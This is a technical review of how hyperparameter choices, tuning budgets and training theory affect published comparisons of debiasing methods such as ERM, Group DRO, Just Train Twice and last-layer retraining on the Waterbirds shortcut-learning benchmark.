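# Hyperparameter tuning and the fair comparison of debiasing methods for shortcut learning

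## Shortcuts, debiasing methods and the settings that must be chosen

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network predicts a label from a feature that accompanies an object, such as the scenery behind a bird, rather than from the object itself. The network scores well on data that resemble its training data but fails when the accompanying feature changes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. A debiasing method is any change to the data, the loss or the training procedure meant to make a network rely less on such features. Researchers usually support a new method by showing that it beats ordinary training on a shared benchmark.

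Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Its score on a given benchmark can vary widely. Three papers measured ERM on Waterbirds, a common benchmark of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They used worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the kind of image the model classifies worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports 21.3%, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 68.8%, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.5%.

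All three teams started from the same network, a ResNet-50 with weights pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and from the same 4,795 training images. The settings differed:

- The 21.3% comes from a run with a penalty on large weights ten thousand times the usual strength (1.0 in place of 0.0001) and a very small learning rate of 0.00001. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to stop the network from fitting its training images perfectly, and they ran ERM under this penalty as a control for their own method. They did not present it as the best that ERM can do. With the usual penalty and 300 passes through the data, their ERM reached 60.0%; after a single pass it reached 6.7%; after a small search over settings, 63.7%.
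- The 68.8% comes from one fixed recipe that Izmailov and colleagues did not tune on Waterbirds: a learning rate that starts at 0.003 and declines along a cosine curve, the usual penalty, batches of 32 images and 100 passes. Their detailed results give 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over three runs.
- The 85.5% is the best of 50 random combinations of settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose both the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The winner had a learning rate of 0.0001, a penalty of 0.001, batches of only four images and a stopping point near pass 257. The figure is a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

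A fourth result shows that ERM's accuracy can differ by about nine points between nearly identical setups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) searched the same three pairs of learning rate and penalty as Sagawa's team, and also chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They used batches of 64 instead of 128 for computational convenience. Their ERM reached 72.6%, compared with 63.7% in the earlier search. Batch size or luck may explain the difference.

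### Features, groups and accuracy on Waterbirds

Sagawa's team built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training data, 95% of each class appears on its matching background.

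The *core feature*, here the bird, defines the class and stays predictive when the data change. The *shortcut feature*, here the background, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Many researchers call it the "spurious feature". Images are *bias-aligned* when the background points to the right class and *bias-conflicting* when it points to the wrong one. A *group* is all examples that share one class and one value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups.

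| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues state the total of 4,795, the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and the 95-to-5 split. Izmailov and colleagues and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) list all four group counts, which add up to that total. Two other papers give the same counts under the wrong group names. The table in Idrissi and colleagues swaps both pairs of labels, listing 3,498 as waterbirds on water and 56 as landbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four counts in reverse order.

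The last column of the table shows why average accuracy hides the problem. Take a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. On waterbirds on land it is right 0% of the time, and likewise on landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy exposes the failure, because it takes the minimum over groups and not the mean:

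$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one.

By convention, average accuracy on Waterbirds weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. Sagawa's team does this because the test data split each class evenly between land and water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues scored 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. They report the weighted average, 97.3%, while the plain mean is 85.4%.

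### The settings and how researchers choose them

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, as opposed to the network's weights, which training adjusts. Training takes a small *batch* of examples, computes the direction in which their loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a short step the other way. The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the length of the step:

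$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The Waterbirds runs above use the plainest one, stochastic gradient descent.

An *epoch* is one pass through the training data. Epochs are a poor measure of how much a network has been trained, because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. One epoch of Waterbirds takes 38 steps with batches of 128 and 1,199 steps with batches of four. The 60.0% figure therefore comes from about 11,400 steps of training (300 epochs), and the 85.5% figure from about 308,000 (257 epochs).

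*Weight decay*, the penalty mentioned above, discourages large weights by adding a term $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. It cannot always be varied alone. Sagawa and colleagues had to choose a new learning rate for each strength of the penalty to keep training stable, so their 60.0% and 21.3% runs differ in both penalty strength and learning rate. *Early stopping* ends training before the network fits its data completely. Some researchers fix a small number of epochs in advance, while others train for many epochs, score the network after each one and keep the best version. A *loss weight* multiplies the loss of some examples, groups or penalty terms to set how much they count in each step.

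To choose among settings, researchers fit the weights on the training data, compare settings on the *validation data*, and measure the chosen model on the *test data*. The *selection rule* is the score and data they use to pick one model from all those they tried. Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires a *group-labeled validation set*, even for methods that need no group labels in training. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which only 133 are waterbirds on land, so one image in that group changes its accuracy by three quarters of a percentage point. Sagawa's team spread each class evenly over the two backgrounds in the validation data, but warned that validation data in practice might be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder and noisier.

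*Grid search* tries every combination on a list. *Random search* draws combinations at random from given ranges. The number of combinations a method may try is its *tuning budget*. Equal budgets can cover different shares of the possible combinations. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method 50 random draws. For ERM, they allowed three learning rates, five strengths of weight decay and seven batch sizes, or 105 combinations, so 50 draws can cover almost half of them. Just Train Twice has two more settings, for which they allowed six and three values. That makes 1,890 combinations, of which 50 draws cover less than 3%.

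### Five training methods and their extra settings

**Empirical risk minimization** minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$.

Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images are bias-conflicting, so they contribute 5% of the terms in this sum, and a network can greatly reduce the average loss using the background alone. ERM has only the settings that every method shares: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch.

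**Reweighting and subsampling** change how much each group counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss of every example by a weight $w_g$ that depends on its group, usually the inverse of the group's share of the data:

$$J_{\text{RW}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_g = \frac{n}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. On Waterbirds this gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.4. In practice researchers often get the same effect by drawing batches in which all groups are equally likely. Subsampling instead discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. Both techniques can also balance classes in place of groups, and then they need no labels for the background. Neither adds a setting, provided that the researcher accepts the inverse-share weights;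 anyone who tunes the weights adds one or more. Idrissi and colleagues found that such simple balancing rivals more complex methods on several benchmarks.

**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimization, is the method that Sagawa's team proposed for neural networks. It minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples of group $g$.

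Jumping to the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and adjusts it gradually. At each step it multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network with each group's gradient multiplied by its weight. Groups with high loss gain influence as long as their loss stays high. Reweighting, by contrast, fixes the weights by group size before training starts.

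Group DRO adds the step size $\eta_q$, which Liu and colleagues left at its default of 0.01 and Idrissi and colleagues fixed at 0.1. A common variant has another hyperparameter, $C$, and adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss because small groups tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. The addition is 0.134 × $C$ for waterbirds on land and 0.017 × $C$ for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole values of $C$ from 0 to 5. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

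**Just Train Twice** is for training data without group labels. Liu's team first trains an ordinary ERM network for a limited number of epochs $T$ and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies. They then train a fresh network in which those examples count $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

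The idea is that a briefly trained network has learned the shortcut but has not yet memorized the exceptions, so its errors help identify the bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it held roughly 257 images. With the chosen $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ of 100, the images in the error set make up about 85% of every epoch of the second training.

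The performance of Just Train Twice depends heavily on its two extra settings, $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. Liu and colleagues found high worst-group accuracy for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and lower accuracy outside that range. When $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, the second training is ERM. Given enough validation data, Just Train Twice should therefore never do worse than ERM if the search includes this value, even if the idea behind the method is poor.

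**Deep feature reweighting** retrains only the last layer of a network. Kirichenko and colleagues devised it after testing ERM networks on birds against a plain gray background. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on images with backgrounds and 93.7% on images without. The network had evidently learned the core feature but given the background too much weight in the final decision.

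Last-layer retraining keeps all but the last layer of the network trained by ERM. It then uses logistic regression to fit a new final classifier to the features of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Izmailov and colleagues took these images from the validation set, where the smallest groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set of the four groups has at most 532. They averaged ten classifiers, each fitted to a different balanced subset, and worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 91.1%. The extra settings are the strength of the penalty in the logistic regression, for which they tried seven values, and the choice and size of the held-out set.

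The comparison with other methods is uneven in one respect, because deep feature reweighting fits weights to group-labeled validation images that most of its rivals use only for tuning. Equal group sizes may matter less than the method's inventors supposed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* examines a recent finding that retraining the last layer improves accuracy on the worst group even when the held-out images are an imbalanced part of the training set.

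### The method or the settings

When one method beats another, some of the difference may come from the settings rather than the method. The published comparisons of Group DRO with ERM on Waterbirds show how widely that share can vary. The table also includes a comparison from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which reports tuning every method manually, with a comparable number of configurations for each.

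| Source | Settings | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch, same settings for both | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong weight decay, same settings for both | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Usual weight decay, 300 epochs, same settings for both | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Small grid search for each, plus $C$ for Group DRO | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
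| Izmailov and colleagues | ERM untuned, Group DRO tuned with early stopping | 68.9% | 90.7% | 21.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | ERM tuned anew, Group DRO figure taken from Sagawa's team | 72.6% | 91.4% | 18.8 |
| *Automated Background Swapping* | Manual tuning of both | 74.9% | 82.2% | 7.3 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 random combinations for each | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |

Group DRO scores higher than ERM in every row, by margins ranging from less than 2 points to 79. In the last row, the margin is smaller than the standard deviation of the Group DRO result, which is 3.4 points. Most of the variation is in ERM's scores, which span 79 points, compared with 15 for Group DRO.

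The table also shows that using the same settings for both methods does not make the comparison fair, since the strong penalty works well for Group DRO and badly for ERM. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses shared settings so that any gain must come from the new method and not from an adjusted hyperparameter. It runs ERM with the most common published settings, without tuning or early stopping, and keeps them for the new method. However, the shared settings may still happen to suit the new method better. The alternative is to choose settings separately for each method, using the same search. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) runs a random search for every method and selects the settings by worst-group accuracy in each case.

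Other recent papers reuse old baseline results. *NeuronTune* (2025) lists ERM on Waterbirds at 72.6% worst-group and 97.3% average accuracy, the same figures that Liu's team published in 2021, and *Evidential Alignment* also gives 72.6%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tunes rival methods under its own budget only on datasets that have no published numbers. Researchers who do rerun the baseline still get different results. In November 2026, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima compared their own ERM result of 51.0% with the published 72.6% in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They explained that they had refitted only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple training run, and had measured accuracy on a different, pooled set of images.

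A little notation makes the question exact. Write $s_A(h)$ for the worst-group accuracy of method A under settings $h$. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the settings behind two published scores, and let $h_B^*$ be the settings that B would have received from a search as thorough as the one A enjoyed. Then

$$s_A(h_A) - s_B(h_B) = \underbrace{s_A(h_A) - s_B(h_B^*)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{s_B(h_B^*) - s_B(h_B)}_{\text{tuning}}$$

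In the work of Izmailov's team, tuned Group DRO scored 21.8 points higher than untuned ERM. If a thorough search had raised their ERM to the 85.5% that Idrissi's team found, tuning would account for 16.6 of those points and the method for 5.2. This split is only illustrative, because the two teams used different code and search ranges, and Group DRO itself reached only 87.1% in the search by Idrissi's team. Published scores rarely include $s_B(h_B^*)$, so separating the two terms requires running both methods under the same search.

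## What theory says about training time and loss weights

Theory is more informative about training time and loss weights than about the other settings that researchers tune. It explains why a network learns the background before the bird, and why a loss weight that matters early in training can stop mattering later. These results come from simplified networks and artificial data, so they cannot predict a ResNet-50's score on Waterbirds.

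### Why gradient descent fits the shortcut first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a problem small enough to follow step by step. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. This XOR is the core feature. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the bias-conflicting ones. The other numbers are noise. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of a network with one hidden layer on the logistic loss, using fresh examples at every step.

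At the start the network's outputs are close to zero, so all examples pull on the weights about equally. The weight on a single input then moves roughly in proportion to the correlation between that input and the label. If 5% of examples are bias-conflicting, this correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the shortcut. It is zero for each of the two core inputs, because neither says anything about the label without the other. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, one step changes the two parts of a hidden unit's weights as follows:

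$$\Delta w_{\text{shortcut}} \approx \eta\,\big(w_{\text{shortcut}} + s_0\big), \qquad \Delta w_{\text{core}} \lesssim \eta\,\big(w_{\text{core}} + s_0/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the size of the random starting weights. Both parts grow exponentially, but the constant push is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for the core feature. The shortcut owes its lead to this head start and not to a faster rate of growth.

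The core feature then has a second disadvantage. Define an example's *margin* $m$ as its label (+1 or −1) times the network's raw output, or logit, so that correct predictions have a positive margin. Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by $1/(1+e^{m})$. Once the network predicts from the shortcut, bias-aligned examples have a large positive margin and therefore tiny gradients. These examples are nearly all of the data, and the network needs their gradients to learn the core feature too. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core feature's growth slows exponentially as the shortcut's margin rises. After about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones as $d$ grows.

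The theorem assumes small starting weights, large batches, and a share of bias-conflicting examples that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. The last assumption matters most. Bias-conflicting examples have negative margins and pull hard against the shortcut, and the proof requires them to be so rare that their combined pull never stops the shortcut from growing.

Other models give the same order under different assumptions. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs contain a core patch of strength $\beta_c$ and a shortcut patch of strength $\beta_s$. With a share $\varepsilon$ of bias-conflicting examples, the network learns the shortcut first if

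$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

For Waterbirds, where the figure is 5%, the shortcut has to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature to satisfy this condition. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even from imbalanced data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* contains a similar theorem for the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights. Batch size may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that full-batch training favors the shortcut, while small batches favor the core feature.

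### Whether longer training helps

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about long training. Each of their features is a parity, the product of several ±1 inputs; XOR is, up to sign, a parity of two inputs. In a typical experiment, the shortcut is a parity of four inputs, the core feature is a parity of ten, and the two agree on 90% of examples. The initial gradient toward a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for each additional input in the parity, where $n$ is the total number of inputs, so the network again learns the shortcut first. It later learns the core feature too, and in their experiments it did so even when the two features agreed on 99% of examples.

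Their formula for the delay follows from the pull $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest still outputs almost nothing. The best a shortcut-only classifier can do is to give bias-aligned examples a margin of

$$\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and bias-conflicting examples a margin of $-\gamma^*$. At these margins, each bias-aligned example pulls with strength $\varepsilon$ and each bias-conflicting one with strength $1-\varepsilon$. The average pull toward the core feature is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Without a shortcut, all margins would be near zero and the average pull would be 1/2. The ratio of the two is

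$$4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 5% bias-conflicting examples, the core feature's gradient is 19% of what it would otherwise be. With 1%, it is 4%.

The shortcut does not disappear afterwards. Qiu and colleagues trained a fresh last layer to read the shortcut out of the hidden units, and found that it could still do so after long training when the correlation was strong, even with regularization. Only at weak correlations, around 60% agreement, did the network gradually lose the shortcut. Their explanation uses the loss of a network with a core margin $\gamma_c$ and a shortcut margin $\gamma_s$:

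$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + \varepsilon\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big)$$

For any finite core margin, a positive shortcut margin lowers this loss. At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the best shortcut margin before the network has learned the core feature is $\gamma^*$ = 2.94. Minimizing the formula for a large fixed core margin $\gamma_c$ gives $\gamma^*/2$, or 1.47, although Qiu and colleagues write that the best shortcut margin falls to zero as the core margin grows without limit. The shortcut thus keeps at least half of its original influence on the output. This does not hurt accuracy once the core margin exceeds the shortcut margin, because every group is then on the right side of the boundary.

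The two papers seem to disagree about long training: in one the shortcut suppresses the core feature for as long as the theorem runs, and in the other the core feature always catches up. Most of the conflict comes from the assumptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar let the bias-conflicting share shrink toward zero, while Qiu and colleagues hold it constant. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger constant shares, the shortcut grew, overshot and shrank again, and several hidden units picked up XOR around step 500. Separate groups of units then carried the two features, as Qiu and colleagues had also found. For one idealized hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut:

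$$\tau = \frac{\ln\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/c_0\big)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\gamma^*}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate and $c_0$ the starting strength of the core feature. With $c_0$ = 0.01, the formula gives 18 for a share of 5% and 59 for a share of 1%. A training schedule long enough for one dataset could therefore be far too short for another. Because $\tau$ is a product, reducing the learning rate without adding steps has the same effect in this model as stopping early.

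Neither theory settles whether more epochs help when the dataset is fixed, which is the case that matters most for benchmarks. Both analyses draw new examples at every step, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds sees the same 240 bias-conflicting images in every epoch. The network can memorize these images, and they then have less influence on training whether or not it has learned to recognize birds. Qiu and colleagues did find that slower learning of the core feature went with worse results on datasets of limited size.

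The order of learning also matters for Just Train Twice, which uses the errors of a briefly trained network to find bias-conflicting examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first training must last at least until the shortcut dominates, or the errors will carry little information about the groups. Qiu and colleagues give a case in which no stopping time may work. They used "staircase" functions, which add up parities of increasing length, so a network learns them one piece at a time. When one staircase was the shortcut and another was the core feature, the network learned both at once. The overlap between the examples it misclassified and the true bias-conflicting ones (their intersection divided by their union) stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time, and giving the misclassified examples more weight did not raise worst-group accuracy.

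### Why loss weights fade

Reweighting is the obvious way to give rare examples more influence on training, but it has a weakness when a network can classify all of its training data correctly, as large networks usually can.

Take the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which the logistic and cross-entropy losses closely resemble at large margins. Multiplying the loss of one example by a weight $w$ gives

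$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

Weighting an example by $w$ gives the same loss as subtracting the constant $\ln w$ from its margin.

The margins, however, do not stay constant. Consider a linear classifier that already gets every training example right. Doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, without changing a single prediction. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite size, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. Write the weight vector as $r\,u$, where $r$ is its length and $u$ its direction. The direction alone determines the predictions of a classifier without an intercept. If $m_i(u)$ is the margin of example $i$ at length one, the weighted loss is

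$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-r\,m_i(u)} = \sum_i \exp\!\Big(-r\Big[m_i(u) - \frac{\ln w_i}{r}\Big]\Big)$$

As $r$ grows, the term with the smallest bracket dominates the sum, so gradient descent favors the direction that makes the smallest bracket as large as possible. The weight enters the bracket only through $\ln w_i / r$, which goes to zero. In the limit, the favored direction is therefore the one whose smallest margin is largest. This is called the maximum-margin classifier, and it is the same for all positive weights.

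A weight of 100 is equivalent to a logit shift of $\ln 100$ = 4.6. That is a large correction when typical margins are around 5, but less than a tenth of the margin when they are around 50. On Waterbirds, inverse-share weights make a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, which is equivalent to a shift of 4.1.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument that covers whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it in the training set. Copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary, because it depends on where the points lie, not on how many lie there. The argument also applies to batches that draw rare groups more often, since these repeat the same images.

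Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for linear classifiers and extended the analysis to a class of neural networks, explaining an effect that Byrd and Lipton had observed in experiments in 2019. They also showed that after $t$ steps, the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin one has an upper bound proportional to $1/\ln t$. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A network can thus reach perfect training accuracy long before the loss weights stop mattering, and the theorem about the limit may be little help in predicting the result of a run of ordinary length.

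Xu and colleagues also show that loss weights keep their effect, however long training lasts, if no classifier of the chosen kind can get all examples right. In that case, enlarging the classifier's parameter vector increases the loss on the errors, so the loss on the inseparable part of the data has a minimum at a finite vector size. The position of that minimum depends on the loss weights.

### Early stopping and weight decay

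Both of these settings preserve the effect of loss weights by keeping margins small. The simplest possible case, one example and one trainable weight, makes the effect easy to calculate. Under the exponential loss with a very small learning rate, the margin after training time $t$ (steps times learning rate) is

$$m(t) = \ln(1 + w\,t)$$

With a weight decay term $\lambda m^2$ and unlimited training, the margin instead settles where

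$$w\,e^{-m} = 2\lambda m$$

The following table compares the margins for loss weights of 1 and 100. For a classifier that has to balance two groups, only the ratio of the margins matters, because multiplying all margins by the same factor does not change its predictions.

| Setting | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $t$ = 10 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Stop at $t$ = 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
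| Stop at $t$ = 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| Weight decay 1 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Weight decay 0.00000001 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 1.3 |

The values 1 and 0.0001 are the two penalties that Sagawa's team used on Waterbirds. A network with millions of weights will not reproduce these margins, but the direction of the effect fits their results. Group DRO, which also weights group losses, did better with the strong penalty of 1 than with the usual 0.0001.

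In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examine how the weights affect learning before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the two common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

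They explain this with a simplified model that uses squared loss and treats the features of each example as freely adjustable. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its singular value, which measures how strongly the distinction appears in the table of training labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, their singular value is about $\sqrt{R}$ times as large, so the network learns them $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner. Loss weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency cancel this difference. Weighted and unweighted training still reach the same solution, because the model can fit all labels exactly, so reweighting changes only the course of training. This result is for imbalanced classes and may not carry over to shortcut learning, because the model contains no shortcut feature.

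### Losses that keep the weights effective

A different loss function can make weights last without early stopping. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss at large margins is $1/m^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 0$. A weight then has the effect

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\big(m / w^{1/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha}}$$

It divides the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$ instead of subtracting a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, an example with weight 100 has the loss of an unweighted example with one hundredth of its margin, whether that margin is 5 or 50. In a linear classifier, the length $r$ now factors out of the loss:

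$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\big(r\,m_i(u)\big)^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i(u)^{\alpha}}$$

The best direction is the one that minimizes the second sum, and it depends on the weights at every length.

The right weight under this loss is much larger than the imbalance ratio. For two classes with an imbalance of $\tau$ to 1, and with far more dimensions than examples, Wang and colleagues prove a low error bound for weights near $\tau^3$. At 10 to 1, that means a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. The cube arises because examples in very high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the margin $m$ of each example comes mostly from its own contribution to the classifier. That contribution is proportional to the example's gradient, which for $\alpha = 1$ and weight $w$ is $w/m^2$. The margin $m$ is therefore proportional to $w/m^2$, and so to $w^{1/3}$.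 A rare class with $\tau$ times fewer examples must have $w^{1/3} = \tau$, or $w = \tau^3$, to contribute as much in total as the common class. In the same setting, if the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8.

Wang and colleagues then trained networks past 100% training accuracy without regularization. Weights improved results with the polynomial loss on both of their image datasets but had little effect with cross-entropy. Their comparison with other losses also shows how much a search range can matter. On imbalanced photographs of cats and dogs, the "vector-scaling" loss reached only 58.6% accuracy when they searched the ranges that its inventors had published. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10%, which moved it from behind the polynomial loss to 2% ahead.

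Cross-entropy can also keep its exponential tail if the group factor multiplies the margin instead of the loss. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, use the loss $e^{-f_g m}$, where $f_g$ is a factor, or temperature, for group $g$. They show that long training leads toward a solution in which every example satisfies

$$m_i \geq \frac{1}{f_{g_i}}$$

up to a common scale. A group with a smaller factor thus receives a larger margin, and the difference survives however large the network's weights become. For imbalanced classes, their error bound is lowest when $f_g$ is proportional to the square root of the class size, so a class with 100 times fewer examples should get 10 times the margin. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with that imbalance, tempering the final classifier raised worst-class accuracy from 21.5% to 57.2%. Tempering the features instead gave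 25.9%. When groups differ from classes, as on Waterbirds, only the features can carry the temperature, so the larger gain may not transfer. Adding a constant to a group's logits, by contrast, is no remedy, since it amounts to the same shift as an ordinary weight.

*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error …* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) studies margin adjustment in a linear model with a core feature and a shortcut feature, where rare examples are fitted to larger target values. Raising those targets improves accuracy on the bias-conflicting group but lowers average accuracy. In a simulation with 200 examples, of which 10 were bias-conflicting, raising the targets reduced worst-group error until they matched the inverse group shares. Beyond that point, the majority became the worst group. An explicit penalty on large weights reduced the error further, but it changes only constant factors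 in the paper's bounds. Margin-adjusted losses should therefore depend less on weight decay than reweighted losses.

### The best weight in last-layer retraining

When only the last layer is retrained, loss weights often keep their effect, because a linear classifier on fixed features often cannot fit all the data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) find the weight on the rare class that gives the lowest worst-class error. They study two classes and assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in all directions, and that the last layer minimizes squared loss.

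Let $d$ be the number of features, $n_{\text{rare}}$ the number of examples in the rare class, and $R$ the ratio of common to rare examples. Their formula, rewritten in these terms, is

$$w^* = R + (R - 1)\,\frac{d}{2\,n_{\text{rare}} - d}$$

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight. The second is a correction that depends on the number of features per rare example. With many features, the classifier can partly fit the noise in the few rare examples, so its training loss on them understates its error on new rare examples. The extra weight compensates for this.

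If 20% of examples are rare, inverse frequency gives a weight of 4. The best weight is 4.2 with 50 examples per feature, 7 with five, and 13 with about three. The correction grows without limit as the number of features $d$ approaches $2n_{\text{rare}}$, the number of examples in a balanced subsample. When $d$ is larger than that, no finite weight can equalize the errors of the two classes.

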